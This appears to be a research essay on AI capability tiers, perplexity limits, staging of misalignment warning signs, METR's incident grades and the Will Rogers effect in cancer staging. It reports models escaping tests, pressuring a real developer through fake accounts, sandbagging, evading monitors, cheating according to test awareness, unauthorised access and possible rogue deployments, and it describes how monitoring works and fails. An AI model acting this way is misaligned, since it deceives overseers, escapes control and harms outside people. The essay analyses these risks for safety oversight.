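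OpenAI gave advance notice in cybersecurity too. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models*, OpenAI's models improved their results in internal hacking contests from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, and the company warned that upcoming models might reach High. It planned to tighten access, strengthen infrastructure, increase monitoring and have outsiders try to break its safeguards. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It relied on refusal training, classifiers, and a slower process for finding and disrupting misuse after the fact, and it strengthened these safeguards with each later release. For GPT-5.6, for example, it added classifiers that detect signs of cyber abuse in the model's internal activity.

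### The Astra sequence

OpenAI's plan for the Critical tier was simpler and less specific. Its framework called for no further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to decide on those safeguards while responding to the Hugging Face incident, in which two of its other models had broken out of a test.

Much of what OpenAI paused was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

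| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Its research systems needed stronger protection | Stopped research runs in which leading models could execute code or use internet tools, then allowed work to resume case by case; paused some RL training for two weeks |
| August 7 | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements; monitored all use of Astra as an agent |
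| August 18 | It needed stronger evidence of alignment throughout training | Kept its largest planned RL run on hold and did smaller-scale training instead |
| August 28 | The new requirements for large-scale training were in place | Restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra; kept some smaller experiments on hold |
| September 1 | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient for release | Announced limits on access to its most advanced cyber abilities |
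| September 3 | Astra was ready for release | Released it broadly, with the advanced cyber abilities restricted |

OpenAI based its August 7 announcement on expert assessments and on test results from the previous few days, and had reached its conclusion only the night before. It also told the White House. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

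OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's new monitoring. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This applies the same "cannot rule out" rule to a single task instead of a whole model.

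The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI already required this monitoring for RL training and tests with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and after August 7 it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

At release, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and some companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme that OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI planned to widen access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, it relied on stronger refusals and monitoring. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI's classifiers could still block some of the requests that the model didn't refuse. Axios pointed out in *OpenAI to limit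 access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits also ruled out some legitimate defensive work.

### Did the Critical tier constrain OpenAI?

There is a good case that the tier worked. OpenAI paused work on a valuable model, paid for expensive monitoring and kept the model's most dangerous abilities from most customers. It extended monitoring to all tool use with the August 7 announcement, so the tier clearly caused at least that change. OpenAI also acted before it was sure that Astra was Critical. If it had waited until it reached that conclusion on September 1, it might have spent another 25 days working on the model under weaker controls.

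The tier's effect on the release date is harder to judge. A spokesperson told Fortune that Astra was late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe. The two-week pause in training was therefore a response to an actual intrusion, and neither model involved was rated Critical. OpenAI might have paused for just as long without a Critical tier.

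Sceptics can point out that OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming that the model had reached Critical, its highest tier, and 27 days after first raising that possibility. It restarted large-scale training for Astra's successors before it confirmed the rating. The framework's rule against further development never stopped all work on Astra, because OpenAI let work that met the new controls continue. OpenAI also chose the safeguards and decided for itself that they were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or limiting some releases, but that "neither is stopping." Anthropic maintained that its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause.

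OpenAI's own evidence partly supports the sceptics. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. This means OpenAI released its first Critical model with monitoring that was in one respect less reliable than it was for the previous model.

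OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but a model would also receive fewer flags if it left less evidence for monitors to find. OpenAI also argued more broadly for release, saying that defenders should have models like Astra so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers do. Its framework allows the release of a Critical model once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, so a quick release did not by itself break the rules.

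It matters more whether any result would have made OpenAI wait longer. Its September 1 announcement gives Astra's refusal rate, for example, but not the minimum acceptable rate. If OpenAI had published pass marks for its safeguards on August 7, outsiders could have checked whether the tier actually constrained the company.

### Google's earlier, lighter responses

On August 18, many Astra projects were still on hold because OpenAI had not finished moving them to more secure systems. An earlier trigger can give a company time to do this work before a model reaches the top tier. Google has two kinds of earlier trigger.

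When a model reaches one of Google's alert thresholds, the company looks more closely at how near the model is to a Critical level. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner", according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). When a model reaches a Tracked level, Google assesses the risk and applies safeguards in proportion to the smaller harm. At a Critical level, Google also reviews a detailed safety case before releasing the model outside the company and, for the most advanced research abilities, before using it internally on a large scale.

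A model could reach a Tracked level without being near a Critical one. But Google has no Tracked level for cybersecurity, so a model like Astra could set off an alert there without first passing through a lower tier.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research organization GovAI, welcomes the Tracked levels and suggests that other companies consider something similar. But it criticizes Google for not explaining how "significant" harm from weapons differs from "severe" harm, the only difference between the two levels in that area. The definition of the Tracked level for stealth includes "cannot rule out", which puts the burden of proof on Google from the start, but Google does not specify which evaluations could meet that burden or what happens when its teams disagree.

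### Limits based on perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of threshold in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits and would need safeguards before each step up. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed earlier in November.

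Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N tokens that actually come next, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the log-perplexity is about 0.77 and the perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15. On average, the model is slightly more uncertain than if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss". They usually measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

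Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction. He expects more of them when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that companies commit not to cross a shared limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. This would settle in advance what has to happen before work can continue, which OpenAI had not done for Astra.

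The measure also has serious problems. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that companies divide text into tokens differently. Imagine two models that predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company splits the passage into 125 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 100/125, or 0.80. If the other splits it into 150, its model scores 0.67 and appears to have passed Pachocki's range. Companies could fix this problem by dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens and testing on the same text.

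Perplexity's omission of everything a model learns after pretraining would be harder to fix. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A perplexity limit could have let o3 through without new safeguards.

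Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, in part because it does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. A limit would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which, as Lorica notes, has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

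Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could game a perplexity limit. For example, a model that never uses the letter "Z" could be extremely capable but stay within the limit because it would predict ordinary text badly. They still think a limit would be better than nothing and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They would use it alongside other measures.

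Even without gaming, nobody has shown that a particular perplexity score marks a change in danger. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Two companies could therefore agree on whether a model had crossed the limit without knowing whether crossing it made the model more dangerous.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair only if companies can choose the milestone after one of them has reached the limit, because they could fail to meet a milestone fixed beforehand and would then have to stop. So far, Pachocki has suggested only an example of a milestone.

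## Can warning signs of misalignment be arranged in stages?

Perplexity, like most of the companies' tiers, measures ability. Misalignment also depends on propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it has the choice. If deceptive or unauthorised behaviour progressed regularly from mild to serious, developers could stage it as oncologists stage a tumour, and treat mild signs as a warning of more serious behaviour. Several organisations have published scales that could be a starting point, but no published study appears to have shown that a model's place on any of them predicts serious incidents.

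### Why propensities are hard to grade

A single success can prove that a model has an ability. Once Astra had broken into a hardened browser, no repeat was needed to show that it could. A propensity, however, is a rate that depends on the situation. One deceptive act doesn't show how often a model deceives people, and a thousand honest acts in one setting are weak evidence about its behaviour in another.

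According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation that a model performs in a particular context. A computation is misaligned if it can influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Under that definition, a whole model has no single degree of misalignment. To rate a whole model, someone has to choose which situations to count and how much weight to give each.

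Anthropic distinguishes "pervasive" misalignment, which appears across a broad range of situations, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears in conditions so narrow that testing could plausibly miss it. Mowshowitz objects that the narrow condition could be the model's confidence that it is not being tested. Context-dependent misalignment would then be at least as dangerous as the pervasive kind.

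A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much opportunity matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the test, in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code.

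Nine runs in 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. If AISI had switched off internet access, the same model could not have reached that developer, and its rate would have been zero. A stage based on this rate would therefore have dropped even though the model had not changed. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

Training can also remove a warning sign without removing its cause. Paracetamol lowers a fever without curing the infection, so after giving it, a doctor can no longer judge the illness by the patient's temperature. Similarly, a developer who finds deception in a test can train the model until it stops deceiving in that test. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to be honest only in situations that resemble the test.

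Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists several ways training could produce misalignment. Some would leave no visible trace in the data from the later stages of training. For instance, thousands of examples that each look harmless could together teach a bad habit. In the most worrying case, which researchers call deceptive alignment, the model hides its misaligned reasoning and deliberately produces data that looks harmless. Anthropic considers the accidental kinds less severe because it sees no reason to expect them to be strategic or consistent across contexts.

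### When a model recognises a test

Suppose a model acts without authorisation in a share *r* of the situations it takes to be real, and never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of its tests, then

observed rate = r × (1 − a)

Three invented models show the consequence.

| Model | Rate in situations it takes to be real | Tests it recognises | Rate that testers observe |
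|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Newer model that behaves better | 2% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Newer model that spots tests better | 20% | 91% | 1.8% |

Testers would see the same improvement in both newer models, even though one would misbehave ten times as often as the other in real use. Anthropic and AISI have this problem with actual models. According to XenoSpectrum, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models were more aware of being tested.

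An experiment at Anthropic provides more direct evidence that recognition can change behaviour. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high marks from whatever was grading its work, then gave it coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. As Mowshowitz recounts, the model cheated significantly less when the researchers presented the tasks as a test for cheating, and it often explained in its written reasoning that this was the behaviour the test called for. Before the training, presenting the tasks this way made no significant difference. A test that works well on one generation of models could therefore fail on the next.

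The retrained model also seemed fairly well aligned in settings with nothing resembling a grader. Any single grade for the model would be misleading, because its misbehaviour was strong in some situations and apparently absent in others. Since the researchers deliberately trained it this way, the experiment shows that this pattern is possible, but not how common it is.

A model may also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the open internet. A model that attacks what it believes is a practice target is doing roughly what its testers asked.

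Assessors could reasonably disagree about whether such cases are signs of misalignment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's complaint about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of this kind were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that position. A scale that graded only whether the model gained access to a real system would avoid the argument about motive, but it would give a confused model the same grade as a malicious one. A model's written reasoning can help assessors tell the two apart, though developers are finding that it reveals less in newer models than it used to.

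### What the published schemes grade

Google came closest to a staged scale in September 2025, when version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* described two levels of "instrumental reasoning", or reasoning about which steps would help reach a goal. Both levels depend on the model's situational awareness (its ability to discover and use relevant facts about the setting it runs in) and its stealth (its ability to get around basic oversight).

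At Level 1, a model has enough of both abilities that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". At Level 2, Google cannot detect or rule out that danger even when it monitors the relevant outputs, including the model's working notes. For Level 1, Google suggested automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning in high-stakes uses inside the company. For Level 2, it offered only a research programme. It called both levels illustrative and set no rules for deciding whether a model at either level was acceptably safe.

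The boundary between these levels depends on the monitoring as well as the model. If Google built a better monitor, a Level 2 model could return to Level 1 with the same capabilities and goals. Cancer staging differs in this respect, because a patient's cancer doesn't move to an earlier stage when the hospital buys a better drug.

Version 3.1, from April 2026, has a single Stealth and Situational Awareness level, defined almost the same way as the old Level 1. Google regards it as a baseline above which misalignment risks may begin. In its periodic assessments of models at this level, Google may consider their propensities and capabilities and its own defences. It can accept the risk if safeguards have reduced it enough, or if the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that significant harm would require.

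Capability therefore determines the tier, and propensity can affect the response. This is sensible because capability is easier to measure. But the second ground for accepting the risk relies on evidence about how the model behaves, and test awareness weakens that evidence most.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings combines what a model can do with how much people rely on it and how much access it has. A model can meet the threshold without ever having misbehaved. According to Mowshowitz, the August report considers eight ways such a model could lead to catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, planting hidden flaws in code, corrupting the training data of future models and running copies of itself outside the company's control.

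Anthropic also gives the resulting risk an overall rating in words, and METR grades individual incidents.

| Scheme | Levels | What they describe | How they are ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's instrumental reasoning levels (2025) | Two | Capability, relative to monitoring | By how hard the model is to oversee |
| Google's Stealth and Situational Awareness level (2026) | One | Capability | Below the levels for automated AI research, where Google expects greater risk |
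| Anthropic's high-stakes threshold | One | Capability, access and reliance | No order |
| Anthropic's overall ratings | Words such as "very low" and "low" | Expected harm, allowing for safeguards | By amount of risk |
| METR's incident grades | Four tiers on each of two scales | Behaviour in one incident, which is evidence of propensity | By the oversight needed to catch or stop it |

None of these definitions specifies that models pass through the levels in a fixed order, the way most tumours grow before they spread. A model could first appear at any level.

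However, Anthropic's reasoning does depend on something like a fixed order. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model might do nothing harmful, or nothing that anyone would notice, for many months to avoid being caught. The company considered this very unlikely for models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, because it would have expected to see intermediate failures first, with visible, clumsy misbehaviour appearing before competent, hidden misbehaviour.

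Warning signs of misalignment could plausibly appear in stages if a model's abilities grow gradually and it tries things before it is good at them. But Mowshowitz argues that a model that understands the consequences of being caught may hold back until it expects to succeed, which could be long after it gains the necessary ability. People often behave this way when they have only one chance. The signs would then no longer appear in order in the most capable models, where a warning matters most. Anthropic gave less weight to the good record of its earlier models when it assessed Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability was larger than usual.

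### How METR graded 44 incidents

METR has done the most to sort real cases of misbehaviour. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, it collected cases in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases and grades each on two scales. The overreach scale covers how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. The deception scale covers what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions.

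Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the behaviour. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it undermines routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored the incidents within each tier, overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

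Keeping two scales is a good choice. One agent might openly take far more access than it needs, while another goes only slightly beyond its task but lies about it. A single scale could put them at the same level even though they call for different responses.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase records of its actions, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it.

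| Source of the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

These incidents are not a representative sample. METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests and included the 18 it thought most interesting. Of the 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports, 13 involved Mythos Preview, seven involved Opus 4.7 and one involved Opus 4.6. These counts can't show which model misbehaves most often, because they also depend on how much Anthropic tested each model, how heavily people used it and how much the company chose to publish. Comparing companies by their incident counts would also favor those that report less.

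The collection also contains only incidents that somebody noticed. An agent that hid its actions completely would not appear in it, so the absence of such cases is not evidence that none exist. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or failed to report much more severe incidents. METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the collection more relevant to ordinary use.

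The grading needs a reliability check too. Opus 4.7 scored the severity of all 44 incidents within their tiers, including the seven it caused itself. METR could ask people and another company's model to grade the same incidents separately, then calculate weighted kappa for each scale.

The wider report looked at whether agents inside four AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR separately assessed the agents' means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase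 substantially in the following months.

Limited means were therefore the main reassurance. A staging system that covered only motive would have left out the factor METR expected to change fastest.

The process also had gaps that would affect any comparison between companies. Participants could withdraw silently before approving the release of their information. METR avoided drawing attention to differences between them, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions.

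### OpenAI's decoy targets

In the decoy test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the tempting targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra still solved some of the assigned tasks legitimately, so it had not simply stopped trying.

In a second test, an automated reviewer had just refused an action by a model doing office work. The model passed if it stopped or looked for a safer alternative, and failed if it tried a similar action again or tried to get around the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

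Unless OpenAI ran very few tests, a gap between 56% and zero is too large to be due to chance. The two models clearly behave differently in this situation, but it is much less clear how far the result applies to other situations.

OpenAI designed the test around an incident that had already happened, and Sol was one of the models involved. Sol's high score shows that the test can detect the behaviour, but the score came after the incident and so did not predict it. A cancer staging scheme has a similar problem when researchers evaluate it on the same patients they used to design it. OpenAI had also strengthened its alignment training after the incident, so Astra may have learned to respect limits in general, or mainly in situations like that one.

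OpenAI's announcement does not discuss whether Astra recognised the decoys as a test. The tests were also simulations in which the usual safeguards monitored the model without stopping it, so 56% is not the rate at which Sol would attack other systems in normal use. Astra's observed rate of zero also leaves its true rate uncertain. For example, if Astra had made no attempts in 100 independent tests, its true rate under the same conditions could still be as high as 3%.

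The decoy test would put Astra at a lower stage than Sol, but AISI's September simulations, in which Astra behaved worse than OpenAI's earlier models, might put it at a higher one. Both tests could be sound, because a model's ranking can depend on which situation the testers chose. Whether a cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, by contrast, does not depend on where the doctor examines the patient.

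### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's overall ratings are the closest thing to a record of how one company's view of misalignment risk has changed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first of the three ratings below.

| Report | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
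| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model | "Low" |

In April, Anthropic also said Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released. This is consistent with the higher rating, because the company considers both how likely a model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed. Suppose an old model attempts sabotage in 2 of every 10,000 tasks and succeeds 5% of the time, which makes 10 successes per million tasks. A new model attempts it half as often but succeeds 15% of the time, which makes 15 successes per million tasks, or 50% more. The new model may also do many more tasks, since people give a more capable model more work and supervise it less.

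A scale based on misbehaviour alone would have moved Mythos Preview down while Anthropic's estimate of the danger was going up.

The August change had a different cause. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic pointed to recent cybersecurity incidents and greater uncertainty, but said its arguments probably still supported "very low". The company raised the rating because it had become less confident in those arguments, without identifying a boundary that a model had crossed. This is a good reason to raise a rating, but an outsider could not have predicted what would cause the change or checked afterwards whether it was the right size.

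Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has strict definitions of "very low", "low" and "medium" risk, though he leans towards "medium" himself. Two people who both put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% could choose different words for it. Probability ranges would at least show whether people disagree about the risk or only about the wording.

METR has reviewed several of these assessments, including the 2025 pilot and two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of the August report for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would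 detect a higher risk.

That last doubt matters because a correct rating can still be weak evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that Anthropic's methods would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating would then reduce the chance of high risk only from 20% to about 16%. If the methods produced a "low" rating just 10% of the time when the risk is high, the same rating would reduce that chance to under 3%.

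Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed any part, although it made no redactions. But if they are right about why the risk is low, a long record of good behaviour would do little to keep it low once a much more capable model arrived.

### What would show that early signs predict serious incidents

To establish prognostic validity, researchers would need to show that signs found in a model before its release predict serious incidents in its later use, and that this holds for several generations of models. They should choose the signs, tests and cut-offs before they know the outcomes, and store each model's results so that nobody can revise them later.

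As in psychiatric staging, the outcome used to validate the scale should be something the scale doesn't already measure, so lying in later tests would be a poor choice for a warning sign based on lying in earlier tests. Unauthorised access to someone else's computers would be a better choice, especially if the people who judge each incident don't know the model's earlier score. Researchers would also need to know how many hours each model worked and what it had access to.

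Anthropic's search for incidents shows how hard it is to count them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

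Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is one in 47,000. The second figure is a better guide to propensity, because a model without internet access has no chance to break into an outside system. Even at that rate, a test with 1,000 runs would have only about a 2% chance of showing at least one incident. Researchers have to look for milder signs that occur more often, and then prove that these are related to the serious incidents. While serious incidents are this rare, even a good sign would produce mostly false alarms.

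The small number of models matters less if the early sign works very well. Suppose researchers rank several models by an early sign and later rank them by their rate of serious incidents. The rankings would sometimes match by luck even if the sign and the incident rate were unrelated.

| Number of models | Chance of a perfect match | Chance of a perfect match or one swap of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
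| 3 | 17% | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 4% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

A match across five or six models would therefore be evidence, if each model had enough incidents to rank it reliably. But steady improvement in alignment training could also produce a match, by making both the early sign and the incidents rarer with each generation. The release date would then predict the incidents just as well. Researchers would need to compare models from the same period, or show that the sign improves on a prediction from release date and capability alone. They would also have to watch for changes in who uses the models, which could change how often incidents follow the sign. In psychiatry, the share of people with at-risk symptoms who developed psychosis fell when clinics began to see different patients.

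The treatment paradox would be a problem too, because a company that finds a worrying sign will usually retrain or restrict the model. Doctors can't keep an untreated copy of a patient, but a company can save a copy of the model before retraining it. It could then give both versions the same long, realistic tasks in a sealed environment and compare how often each does something that would be serious outside it. If the untreated version did this far more often, the sign had indicated a serious problem. If both did it equally often, either the sign was a poor predictor or the retraining had removed only the sign.

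The evidence so far cannot show whether warning signs predict incidents, because the signs were not measured beforehand. OpenAI measured Sol's behaviour around decoys after the Hugging Face incident, and AISI discovered Mythos 5's behaviour in the same runs in which it affected real people.

### Grading without the evidence

There is still a reasonable case for grading signs of misalignment. Testing whether the grades predict serious incidents would require enough of those incidents to study, and people would rather prevent them. Cancer committees also drew up stages before anyone had tested them, and those stages gave researchers a common language for collecting the data that later revealed the stages' faults. If every developer graded incidents on the same two scales as METR, researchers could start to compare models, and could move a boundary when the data showed it was in the wrong place.

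Grades can also be useful without predicting anything. An agent that hides what it did deserves a faster investigation than one that openly exceeds its task, even if neither will ever do anything worse. The first responses, such as reading more transcripts or running another set of tests, take little enough effort that a weak sign justifies them.

The case against staging is strongest when the response is expensive or when a model shows few warning signs. Calling something "stage 1" implies that later stages will follow in order, with time to act before each one. Relying on that is dangerous if a capable model can avoid misbehaving until it expects to succeed. The lowest stage would then contain both well-behaved models and those best at recognising tests, and people would have the least reason to examine either closely.

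Staging could also make the signs less useful. If a sign leads to a burdensome restriction, a developer has a strong incentive to train it away, and may do so without fixing the cause. This can also happen without bad intent, because developers know which tests they will run and tend to improve what those tests measure. Outside testers could slow this by keeping some tests secret and never letting developers train against them.

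These objections are weaker against a system in which a serious warning sign can lead to more safeguards, but an absence of signs does not lead to fewer. The model's capabilities would still determine the minimum safeguards. This works even if warning signs do not appear in a fixed order. For example, a company could pause an agent's access after any incident in the upper half of METR's deception scale, but not loosen its monitoring just because the agent had gone six months without one.

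## What happens when the boundaries of medical stages move?

When doctors move patients from one stage to another, average survival can rise in both stages even though nobody lives longer. In an invented example, three patients are at an early stage and three are at a late one. A more sensitive scan reveals hidden spread in the early-stage patient with the poorest chances, so her doctors move her to the late stage.

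| | Early-stage chances of survival | Early average | Late-stage chances of survival | Late average | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | 90%, 90%, 60% | 80% | 30%, 20%, 10% | 20% | 50% |
| After the scan | 90%, 90% | 90% | 60%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 30% | 50% |

Her own chance of survival is still 60%, and the average for all six is still 50%. Both stage averages rose because 60% is below the old early-stage average and above the old late-stage average. Patients near a boundary usually fall between the two averages, so moving them to the later stage tends to raise both, and moving them back tends to lower both. A hospital that compared its results by stage before and after buying the scanner could easily conclude that its treatment had improved.

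### Two measured cases

*The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985) documented this kind of stage migration in lung cancer. The name comes from a joke attributed to the comedian Will Rogers, that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. Feinstein and colleagues compared patients first treated in 1977 with patients from the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher in the 1977 group as a whole and in each of the three main TNM stages.

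The 1977 patients had also had many new kinds of scan, which revealed spread that earlier doctors would have missed. As a result, many patients who would once have been placed in a good stage were placed in a bad one. Like the 60% patient in the example, they did worse than the patients who remained in the good stage but better than the others in the bad stage.

Migration between stages cannot explain why the whole group did better, because it leaves the overall average unchanged. Feinstein and colleagues also found a "zero-time shift", meaning that survival was counted from a more favourable point in the illness. If doctors find a tumour four months sooner and the patient still dies on the same day, his recorded survival is four months longer. When the researchers compared patients with similar symptoms, which new scans could not change, survival was similar in both groups.

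Stage migration can also happen when people read the same evidence differently. Pathologists give prostate cancers a Gleason score based on how abnormal the tissue looks under a microscope, and a higher score means a more aggressive cancer. In 2005, Albertsen, Hanley and colleagues published a test of whether the scoring had drifted. According to *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, a review of the evidence, a specialist reread 1,858 biopsies in 2002–2004 that other pathologists had scored in 1990–1992. Of the 454 biopsies originally scored 6, the specialist gave 171 (38%) a higher score.

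The average score rose from 5.95 to 6.8, according to a summary by AHRQ, a US government agency for health research. The researchers then calculated death rates adjusted for Gleason score, as they would to compare patients from two periods. Although both calculations used the same men and the same deaths, the rate was 2.08 deaths per 100 person-years with the old scores and 1.50 with the new ones, an apparent fall of 28%.

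Only one specialist reread the biopsies, so some of the increase may reflect that person's habits rather than a change across the profession. The review found only four studies of this kind of drift and rated two of them at high risk of bias. The 28% figure is still a good measure of how far a change in scoring alone can distort a comparison.

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing survival across whole groups of patients instead of stage by stage. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* recommends caution about claims that removing more lymph nodes in lung cancer surgery improves survival at each stage. More thorough examination moves patients with hidden spread into a higher stage, which raises the survival rates of both stages even if no patient lives longer. Moving patients between stages doesn't change survival across the whole group, although a zero-time shift can still distort it.

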